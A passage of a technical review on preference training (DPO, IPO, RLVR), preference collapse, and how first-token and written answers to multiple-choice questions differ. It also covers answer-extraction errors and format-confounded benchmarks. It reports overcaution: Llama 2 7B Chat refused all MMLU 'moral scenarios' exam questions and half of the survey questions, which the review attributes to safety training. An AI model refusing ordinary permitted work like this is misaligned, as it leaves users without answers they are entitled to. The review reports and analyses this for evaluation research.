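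If the reference model already favors one answer, its odds for that answer multiply the optimal model's odds of choosing it. The table shows how often the optimal model chooses A when 70% of raters prefer A.

| β | Reference gives A 10% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5% | 60.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

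When β is small, the optimal model favors the answer most raters prefer, almost regardless of the reference model. With a β of 1 or more, the reference model's probabilities have a large effect, and the optimal model can favor the answer that only a minority of raters prefer.

These one-sided outcomes are called preference collapse, though the term's meaning varies. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, uses it whenever a model favours the preferred reply by more than the raters did. An earlier paper by Xiao, Li and colleagues reserves it for the extreme case where the reference model gives one of the replies almost no probability, so the trained model ignores it too. They found that such reference models are common. When they sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's relative preference was usually close to 0% or 100%,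 while the reward model's was spread much more evenly. They suspect length is the cause, because a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, so the probabilities of two replies of different lengths can easily differ by a huge factor. Option letters are single tokens, so this cause wouldn't apply to them.

Collapse is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat in half of its answers. If 70% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 99.98% of the time is better than one that gives it 70% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues likewise want a model to match the raters only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. But the objective contains only the raters' preferences, so if 70% of them prefer a wrong answer, it amplifies that answer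 just as much.

Real training also stops before the optimum, and the optimum is less extreme when raters are nearly tied. If 51% of raters prefer A, the reference model chooses each answer equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model chooses A about 60% of the time. Stopping early limits this exaggeration, but as Xiao, Li and colleagues point out, training still moves the model toward the wrong target.

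### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a larger β. In the example above, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 70% exactly, but only because the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference gives A 10%, the trained model gives it only 20.6%, as the table shows. A larger β also reduces the improvement in replies that preference training is meant to produce.

Xiao, Li and colleagues instead change the penalty. Their preference matching method maximises the average of *r*(*y*) − log *p*(*y*), which rewards variety and leaves out the reference model. The optimum is exp(*r*(*y*)) divided by its sum over all replies, so if 70% of raters prefer one reply to another, the model produces the two at 70/30 odds, whatever odds it gave them before. They also prove that no other penalty does this, apart from those that add terms that don't affect the optimum.

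In practice the reference model also keeps the text readable. Most strings of tokens are nonsense that the reward model has never learned to score, and one small model began to produce them once the reference was removed. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore used a hybrid that applies the new penalty to replies that are reasonably likely under the reference model and the old penalty to the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and replies grew from 108 tokens to 254. The divergence is still far from zero, and it measures agreement with a reward model rather than with people.

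Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes what the model maximises. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the difference. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that a reply is preferred, while IPO maximises the probability itself. Log-odds grow without limit as raters approach unanimity, but a probability stops at 1. For a single pair, the IPO loss is

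( log[*p*(preferred) / ref(preferred)] − log[*p*(rejected) / ref(rejected)] − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ plays the part of β. The model aims for a fixed gain over the reference and has no reason to go beyond it. If a share *s* of raters prefers A, the squared errors balance at a gain of (2*s* − 1)/(2τ) in A's log-odds. The next table applies this to an even reference, with β and τ both at 0.1.

| Raters who prefer A | RLHF or DPO | IPO | Preference matching |
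|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 52.5% | 51% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 88.1% | 70% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 98.2% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

IPO limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. A τ of about 0.24 would reproduce the 70% share exactly, but it would turn a 90% share into about 84%.

The bottom row, where every label favours A, matters most for DPO. No finite margin minimises the DPO loss there, so the model can keep increasing the odds of A for as long as training lasts, whatever β is. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports this as the main argument for IPO: if preferences are nearly unanimous, DPO overfits them and the KL penalty becomes ineffective. A pair with only one judgement also looks unanimous, unless the model can learn from similar pairs that opinions differ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback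 on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO could overfit in a case where IPO did not.

IPO's fixed target creates its own problem when the reference model strongly favours the rejected reply. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected reply more probability than the chosen one. With τ at 0.1, this happens if the reference model made the rejected reply more than about 148 times as likely as the chosen one, which is quite possible when the replies are long and differ in length.

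### From chat replies to option letters

These calculations apply to whole replies to prompts in the training data. The preference pairs are usually chat replies, and few of InstructGPT's customers asked the model to choose between options. For an option letter on an exam question, there is no share of raters who preferred it to another letter, so the formula can't predict how confident the model should become. Any effect on the letters has to come through the weights that chat and exam questions share, and only experiments can measure its size.

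Even a preference pair for a lettered question may have little effect on the letters' probabilities. Suppose the preferred reply is just "B" and the rejected one just "A". The softmax terms cancel in the DPO gradient, so the step raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's and D's unchanged. SFT on the answer "B" would lower the logits of all three wrong letters. If both replies instead begin with "The answer is", these shared words have the same probabilities in each reply, so their gradients cancel and the pair does not directly train the first token. If both replies choose B and differ only in how well they explain it, the choice of letter may get no direct training either. Answers read from the first token could then change little, or change only as a side effect of training on explanations.

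Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that collapse does carry over to multiple-choice questions. They expect a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies to do the same with A, B, C and D, whether or not its choice is correct. The overconfidence they measured after preference training is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that collapse was the cause.

A small β doesn't make a model certain about every choice, as Ouyang and colleagues' results show. They tested their models on two sets of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun, and measured how evenly the models divided their probability between the two sentences, in bits, where 1 means an even split and 0 means certainty. On Winogender, which has 120 pairs, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.74 bits, the SFT model 0.50, the PPO model 0.62 and the version with the pretraining mix 0.74. On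 CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,508 pairs, the averages were 0.41, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.41. PPO at a β of 0.02 left the model more one-sided than GPT-3, but less one-sided than 16 passes of SFT did, and far from certain. These were comparisons of complete sentences, so answer letters might behave differently.

Training on preferences can also change the written answer without changing the letter probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, listing several possible answers when one was clearly right. They suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. A model trained this way could write a cautious paragraph and still give one letter 99% probability when asked for only a letter.

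### Current practice in Olmo 3

Developers now combine these methods, as in the open model family *Olmo 3*. Its Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and improved at each stage. The Instruct models, which answer directly, were trained in the same order, and their DPO data include multi-turn conversations and pairs chosen to encourage short replies. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, compared with about 47 days to train the base model.

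The preference pairs in *Olmo 3* follow an approach called Delta Learning, in which the contrast between the two responses matters more than the quality of the better one. The paper reports that further SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, while DPO on the same responses, paired with responses from a weaker model, made it better. A possible explanation is that SFT trains the model to copy everything in the chosen response, including habits that may be no better than its own, whereas in the DPO gradient much of what the two responses share cancels. That leaves mainly the ways in which the stronger model's response differs from the weaker one's.

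When the stronger model's response is chosen by design, the labels for each pair are unanimous, and the DPO loss has no finite optimum. How one-sided the model becomes depends on the number of training steps, the learning rate and how consistent the preferences are across pairs. The formula with (7/3)^(1/β) assumes that raters split 70/30, so it is a poor guide to the result.

In RLVR, the program's check replaces the learned reward model. This check often applies only to the final answer or to code that a computer can run (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known example of a model trained this way. Türkoğlu recounts that its developers skipped SFT and used fixed rules to reward correct answers and the right output format, and that its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose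 from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In *Olmo 3*, this stage covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, including some prompts whose answers no program can verify.

With an answer key as the verifier, RLVR can train a model on multiple-choice questions directly, and its objective makes a different prediction from SFT's. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that chooses A with probability *q* earns an average of

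0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

The expected reward rises linearly with *q*, the probability of choosing A, so without a KL penalty the best policy is to choose A every time. With a penalty and a reference model that gives both options equal probability, the odds of choosing A are exp(0.4/β), which puts A at 98.2% when β is 0.1. SFT on the same answer key would put A at 70%. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and not on the model's confidence, so better calibration doesn't increase it.

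A reasoning model, like a model after SFT on worked solutions, may put almost all its probability on one letter by the time it writes the answer. Any remaining uncertainty then shows in how often separate attempts end in different answers.

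## Comparisons of the first-token choice with the written answer

SFT and preference training act on whole replies, so neither ensures that a model's most probable first letter matches the answer in its written reply. Several groups have measured how often the two differ in the same chat models.

### How often the two readings disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, and asked each question ten times with the options in a different order. They gave the survey questions with four instructions. The first was only to select one option. The second was also to give only a single letter, and the third was also to start the answer with a letter.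 The fourth included a dummy question with options named "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C".

To classify the written replies, the team labelled 2,070 by hand and fine-tuned a language model to classify the rest. The model correctly classified about 99% of the labelled replies held back for testing, while simple string matching got 55% right.

On the survey questions, the first-token choice and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. Making the instruction's wording stricter, from the first version to the third, reduced the mismatch for every model except the newer Mistral 7B.

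On MMLU, where the team used only the second instruction, Llama 2 7B Chat had a mismatch of 51.4% and scored 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. Mixtral had a mismatch of 9.0% and scored 66.3% by text and 65.9% by first token. The older Mistral 7B scored 52.0% by text and 51.2% by first token, yet the two readings disagreed on 15.1% of the questions. A study of which answers change during training could therefore get different results depending on which reading it uses, even when total accuracy is almost the same.

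### Preambles, refusals and copied examples

Many chat models open with a phrase such as "Sure", so the option letters get little of the first token's probability. Sometimes the letter comes only a token or two later. In a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token and that Gemma 7B, a Google model, usually repeats "Answer:" before the letter. Reading Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers, so a late letter explains only part of the problem.

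Refusals are another cause. Llama 2 7B Chat refused 51.4% of the survey questions, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. *My Answer is C* attributes these refusals to safety training, which teaches models not to express opinions on sensitive issues. That training also affected MMLU, an exam with an answer key, where the 7B model refused all 895 questions in the subject "moral scenarios", about 6% of the test. The text reading gives it zero for the subject, while the first-token reading records a letter for every question. The zero reflects what a user would have received, but a researcher interested in what the model knows might reasonably want to look past the refusals.

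On opinion questions, a refusal can look like a balanced view. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still uses first-token probabilities to simulate survey answers. It requests the 20 most probable first tokens and keeps those that are option letters. If it finds no usable letter, it assumes an even spread over all the options, so a model that is certain to begin with "I can't" would be recorded as evenly divided.

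The third cause is that models copy the answer from an example in the prompt. When the prompt contained the dummy question with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Replacing "C" with "A/B/C" in the example shifted both the first-token and written answers towards A and B. In five of the six models, the example, which was meant to show the right format, caused more mismatch than the instruction.

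A more direct fix is to write the first words of the model's reply, so that a letter is the natural next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that a fixed opening phrase raised first-token accuracy for every model and test it covered, and more reliably than instructions in the prompt. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests the same approach for simulated surveys. The phrase also prevents the model from opening with a refusal or some reasoning, so the forced answer may differ from what the model would have written by itself.

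### Which reading is more stable

*Look at the Text* tested whether the first-token choice and the written answer stay the same after changes that shouldn't affect them, such as typos, swapped words and reordered options. It measured stability by the entropy of repeated answers, in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time. The table gives MMLU results, and its entropy figures are for reordered options.

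| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Llama 2 7B's first-token score is the same as in *My Answer is C*, but its text score is two points higher, so the difference must come from the written replies or how they were classified.

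The written answer was more stable than the first-token choice for the three models in which the two often disagreed. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the written answer also showed less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe, a method that estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it. Adding the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" changed the first-token choice on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama and Gemma models, but changed the written answer on far fewer.

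The advantage disappeared for Mistral 7B, which usually starts its reply with an option letter, as asked. Its written answers were slightly less stable under typos than its first-token choices, at 0.34 bits against 0.32. Wang and colleagues note that a written reply can also refuse or reject every option, which gives it more ways to vary. In *My Answer is C*, the exception was Mixtral, whose written answers to the survey questions were less consistent than its first-token choices.

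Refusals can also make written answers look more consistent, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B's written replies on "moral scenarios" showed no selection bias because the model never chose an option. Its written answers to survey questions were much more consistent than its first-token choices, but it refused about half of those questions. Some of the stability of written answers therefore comes from refusals. Refusals can't explain the result for Gemma 7B, which rarely answered outside the listed options and still gave much more stable written answers than first-token choices.

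### Errors in extracting the written answer

The accuracy of scoring a written answer depends on the method used to extract the choice from it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared automatic extraction methods with human readers. They ran eight post-trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected subset of MMLU and had four annotators read 1,000 of the replies. The prompts left the reply free, asked for reasoning first, required a fixed answer format, or gave five worked examples. The next table shows agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

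| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8B version | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The search patterns look for phrases such as "The answer is", and xFinder is a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. With a fixed format, all three methods nearly matched the human readers. Without one, the first-token reading did much worse, and reasoning made the other two less reliable as well.

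These errors can change a study's conclusion. When search patterns were used to extract the answers, average accuracy was about the same whether models were asked to reason (57.6%) or to follow a fixed format (57.7%). With xFinder, asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The patterns had failed to find any answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning. On science and mathematics questions, the gain from reasoning was 1.3 points with patterns and 3.6 with xFinder. On humanities questions, there was no gain with xFinder.

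xFinder fails in a different way, by finding answers where the annotators saw none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supports one option but whose last line names another, and 1,000 that argue for several options. The 8B version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. The first figure depends on a strict rule, since many tests would simply accept the last line. A more serious problem appeared when the team gave xFinder ambiguous replies that did not commit to any option. With one wording, the 8B version still assigned a letter in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. Guessing would give about 25%, so xFinder was apparently answering the questions itself. An extractor that does this credits the tested model with knowledge it may not have.

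Search patterns can still misgrade the written answers of newer models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 post-trained models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and their answer. They compared scores from search patterns with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On MMLU, the patterns lowered the score of Qwen-3 4B by 3.1 points and that of Qwen-3 32B by 27.9 points, which moved the larger model down 19 places in the ranking. The score of Gemma-3 27B did not drop. The patterns found an answer in 99.9% of Qwen-3 32B's replies, so almost all of its loss came from the next step, the exact comparison with the answer key. In a mathematics example from another model, that comparison failed because the correct number had a box around it.

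Two checkpoints of one model could format their answers differently, just as two model families do. A training stage that changes only how a model lays out its last line could then appear to remove a quarter of its knowledge. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the extraction rule by scoring the same replies to arithmetic problems with three different rules, which gave accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

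Small details of a rule can matter too. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) first checks whether the opening character of the reply is a valid option letter. Taken literally, it would record B for a reply that starts "Based on" and, on a ten-option test, I for "I am not sure".

### Models that reason before answering

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested how much the first token matters when a model reasons before answering, by forcing models to start with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Gemma 4 31B, a post-trained model, gave nearly all its probability to one token but was about as likely to answer correctly when it started with any of the others. A base checkpoint's accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth. The tokens were opening words, not option letters, but the results show that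 a confident first token can reflect a stylistic habit.

The probability of the letter at the end of the reasoning is not a simple substitute. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes the replies but not the weights. Althoubi fitted a formula that uses six signals, including the probability of the answer's tokens, to predict whether an answer is correct. In the 8B model, a higher token probability raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. In the 32B model, it lowered the predicted chance in both modes. The formula was fitted to mathematics problems with open answers, and each effect is a single estimate that depends on the other five signals, so the change of sign may not hold for option letters. The result is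 consistent with the idea that the final probability mostly measures how strongly the reasoning determines the answer.

Repeated sampling avoids that difficulty, but wrong attempts often agree with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard four-option science questions, Althoubi looked at 94 questions that the 8B model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off. Two wrong attempts at a question chose the same option 77% of the time with reasoning on and 64% with it off. Agreement between attempts is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer when a model reasons.

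A model that reasons before answering may run out of tokens before it gives an answer. In a 100-question pilot for *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), this happened to three small models in reasoning mode on 48 to 80 questions. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of seven models in that pilot and lowered those of three. In *Same question, different history* (2026), which used open-ended questions, GLM-5.1 gave complete answers about 23% of the time with reasoning on and about 95% with it off. If these failures are counted as wrong answers, a model that reached its length limit appears to lack knowledge.

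Other replies are complete but contain no choice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. For 19.2% of the questions, GPT-5 reasoned through the problem and concluded that it could not determine the answer. Claude 3.7 did so for 16.4%. Unlike Llama 2's refusals, these replies had nothing to do with sensitive subjects. A first-token reading would have missed them, and an extractor that always returns a letter would have recorded them as choices.

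Researchers can evaluate many commercial models only by their written answers, because they cannot obtain the option probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, could obtain these probabilities from GPT-4o but not from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it covered.

### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

*My Answer is C* and *Look at the Text* tested only post-trained models, so they don't show at which stage of training the mismatch between the first-token choice and the written answer appears. The mismatch is larger in Llama 2 than in Mistral, which fits the idea that conversational and safety training cause it, but the two families also differ in pretraining and in many other ways. Measuring the effect of one stage would require comparing the first-token choice with the written answer at the checkpoints before and after that stage.

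The way answers are read can reverse the apparent effect of post-training. Suppose a base model scores 38% on MMLU by first token, and its post-trained version has the scores reported for Llama 2 7B Chat in *My Answer is C*. Training appears to lower the score by 3.1 points if both models are read by first token, but to raise it by 3.0 points if the post-trained model is read by its text instead. First-token reading may record the wrong answer for the post-trained model, which does not always begin with its answer. Using a different method for each model mixes the effect of training with the effect of the reading. Reading the text of both models may not work either, because a base model may not answer at all.

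Althoubi tested Qwen3 8B on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning off and on, using the same weights, and it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly with reasoning off and 62.8% with it on. A researcher who compared an early checkpoint that answers directly with a later one that reasons would therefore attribute to the later training a gain that may come partly from the extra text.

The safest design measures both the first-token choice and the written answer, for both the base and the trained checkpoint. The prompt should ask for a single letter and include worked examples to help the base model follow the format. A change in both measures probably reflects a change in the model's choices. If only the first-token choice changes, training may have changed only how replies begin. The total probability of the option letters can help show whether this happened.

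Althoubi also recommends reporting the share of replies with a usable answer next to every accuracy figure. For example, one small model in the Turkish pilot gave a readable answer to only 28 of 100 questions and got 8 of them right, so its accuracy was 8% across all the questions but 29% across its readable answers.

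## Experiments that fine-tune models on multiple-choice questions

One model may score higher than another on multiple-choice questions because it knows more, or only because it has had more training on the format. Researchers can separate these explanations by fine-tuning models on multiple-choice questions and measuring the change. A modest amount of this training explains large differences between models, but a bias toward certain letters or positions often remains.

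### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's task during training, such as adding question-and-answer data. This differs from contamination, where the test's own questions leak into the training data. Developers train on the test task openly. Qwen 1.5, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data, and the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to choose their pretraining mixtures. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before and after November 2023.

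They then fitted a formula to the models' scores:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

*r* is the accuracy of blind guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the point below which models only guess. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the lead was 7.3 points.

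Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests. The gap shrank to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points. Before this training, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards all three families followed much the same trend.

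To test whether the newer models had gained less for some other reason, such as an unsuitable learning rate, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them with the best of five learning rates and kept the original settings for the older models. The gap between the newer and older models was still only 0.5 points.

They also tried to recreate the newer models' lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models for a single pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Further training of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points. A classifier given only a model's compute and MMLU score distinguished newer models from older ones with 64.6% accuracy, but newer models from fine-tuned older ones with only 52.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

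As another check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the test instead of the training. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring. They rewrote both in the lettered format and ran MMLU in the cloze format. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze | Lettered | Lettered, after shared fine-tuning |
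|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The newer models led only when the prompt listed lettered options. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because memorised HellaSwag answers should also help in the test's usual cloze format. The newer models were mostly better at answering lettered questions, and the cloze results give little sign that they knew more than older models trained with the same compute.

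Outsiders can't see how much question data each model's pretraining included, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues even out the differences by briefly fine-tuning every model on question data. They assume that this kind of training stops helping after a point and that the fine-tuning takes every model past it. They also assume that a short fine-tuning run has much the same effect as question data mixed into pretraining. Under these assumptions, they attribute 7.1 points of the newer models' advantage to training on question data and −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9, to everything else.

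The first assumption looks weaker for MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, where the shared training reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the training questions had four options, so the models got little practice with the letters after D. When the team deleted six wrong options from every MMLU-Pro question, leaving four, the training cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

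The same pattern appeared among 36 post-trained models, where newer models scored 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU before the shared fine-tuning and 0.1 points higher afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the developers of early chat models, such as Llama 2 Chat, aimed for replies that people liked and paid less attention to benchmarks. A rise of several points between a base model and its post-trained version could therefore come entirely from practice with the multiple-choice format.

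### Learning to answer with a letter

A model can have learned the answer to a question and still be unable to give its letter. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, studied this by fine-tuning each of ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small base model, on 32,000 lettered questions. Half came from SciQ, a set of science questions, and half from SWAG, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. The response was always a single letter. The table shows accuracy for the final checkpoint.

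| Test | Options | Letters, before | Cloze, before | Letters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyColors | 4 | 31.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 3 to 5 | 24.7% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20.9% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 33.6% | 41.0% | 53.7% |
| PIQA | 2 | 51.6% | 73.4% | 62.4% |

CopyColors is an artificial test of matching an answer to its letter, and it requires almost no other knowledge. The untuned model picked the right text 97% of the time but the right letter only 31%, not much better than chance. Three worked examples in the prompt didn't help, but the fine-tuning raised letter accuracy to 100%.

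On ARC-Easy, the fine-tuned model's lettered score also exceeded its cloze score. Seeing the options side by side may have helped, but the science content in SciQ may have too, since training on SWAG alone gave only 35.3%. The one exception was PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the lettered score stayed 11 points below the cloze score after training.

Models need little training to learn the answer format because the first updates mostly teach format. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) demonstrates this on RTE, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, using "True" and "False" as the answers. The experimenters shuffled the labels, so the data still showed which answers were allowed but not which one was right. At the first training step, the gradient from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient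 from the real data. This agrees with the gradient calculation for SFT.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that much of the benefit of early instruction tuning could come from learning the answer format. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on hundreds of tasks and tested it on 119 others. On the test tasks with a fixed set of labels, the untuned model gave a valid label 27% of the time and the correct one 12.8% of the time. Training on one example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, but random guessing among the valid labels would have scored 42.6%.

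The first 30 points of improvement are not evidence of better understanding. The tuned model was not necessarily guessing, because it may have known some answers and had a systematic bias on others. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, so further training taught the model more than the format.

Kung and Peng also trained models with the task descriptions cut down to a list of valid labels. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on tasks with fixed labels only slightly, from 59.2% to 56.6%. Another instruction-tuned model, T0, gave a valid label just 65% of the time, and restricting its output to valid labels raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 51.3% without further training. Kung and Peng tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and no preference training, so their results may not extend to current assistants.

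### What narrow training data leave out

Fine-tuning on one set of questions may not carry over to another. After training on SWAG alone, OLMo-1B scored 67% on CopyColors with four options and 15% with ten. After training on SciQ alone, it scored 100% and 99%, and after training on the mixture, 100% and 85%. Bunn and colleagues attribute the mixture's lower score with ten options to the four-option training data, but SciQ also has four options, so something else about the SWAG questions must matter too. Their lack of a supporting passage may be one factor, since CopyColors and SciQ both provide context for the answer.

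The fine-tuned model may also do well only in the format it learned. *Amuro and Char* (2024) compared several prompt formats after fine-tuning and found the worst results when the prompt contained only the input and output, with no description of the task. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 93.9% on HellaSwag after training to answer with a letter, but 68.3% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidate texts. Under the same change, an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 89.3% to 69.9% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

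The loss also occurs in the other direction. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with an extra output layer that scores each candidate answer reached 90.8% on HellaSwag using that layer, but 59.2% using its ordinary token probabilities. A drop in cloze accuracy after SFT on lettered questions is therefore weak evidence of forgotten knowledge. Although cloze scoring is a good way to avoid the format problem in base models, it can create a new format problem after fine-tuning.

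### Symbol binding and selection bias

To answer a question with lettered options, a model has to connect each letter with the text beside it, a skill known as symbol binding. A model with weak symbol binding may favour the right text but still give the wrong letter, or it may choose a letter it generally prefers. The usual test is to ask the same question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and record which text the model chooses each time.

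In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) work through an example from the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU. In one scenario the narrator brakes to avoid a ball in the road, and in the other teaches children to play the xylophone. The model must say which of these acts, if any, is clearly wrong.

| Option text | Times chosen in 24 orders |
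|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 8 |
| Only the first is wrong | 11 |
| Only the second is wrong | 5 |
| Neither is wrong | 0 |

The model chose its most frequent answer in 11 of the 24 orders, so its agreement score on this question is 46%. A model that always answered A would score 25%, since each answer text appears beside A in six of the orders. The score measures consistency, not correctness. The model never chose the sensible answer here, which is that neither act is wrong.

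Another test, which takes less compute, moves the correct option to the same letter in every question. A model with no selection bias would be equally accurate whichever letter was used. Xue and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 models after fine-tuning them on MMLU's training questions, with only the correct letter as the response.

| Position of the correct option | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
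|---|---|---|
| Original order | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Always A | 65.7% | 54.8% |
| Always B | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| Always C | 58.4% | 56.3% |
| Always D | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Their bias score, the average absolute change from the original accuracy, was 7.7 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. The two models come from the same family and were trained on the same questions, but the smaller one did best with A and the larger one with B. Xue and colleagues didn't report either model's bias before fine-tuning, so the result shows that models can have selection bias even after training on nearly 100,000 questions, but it doesn't show that SFT caused the bias.

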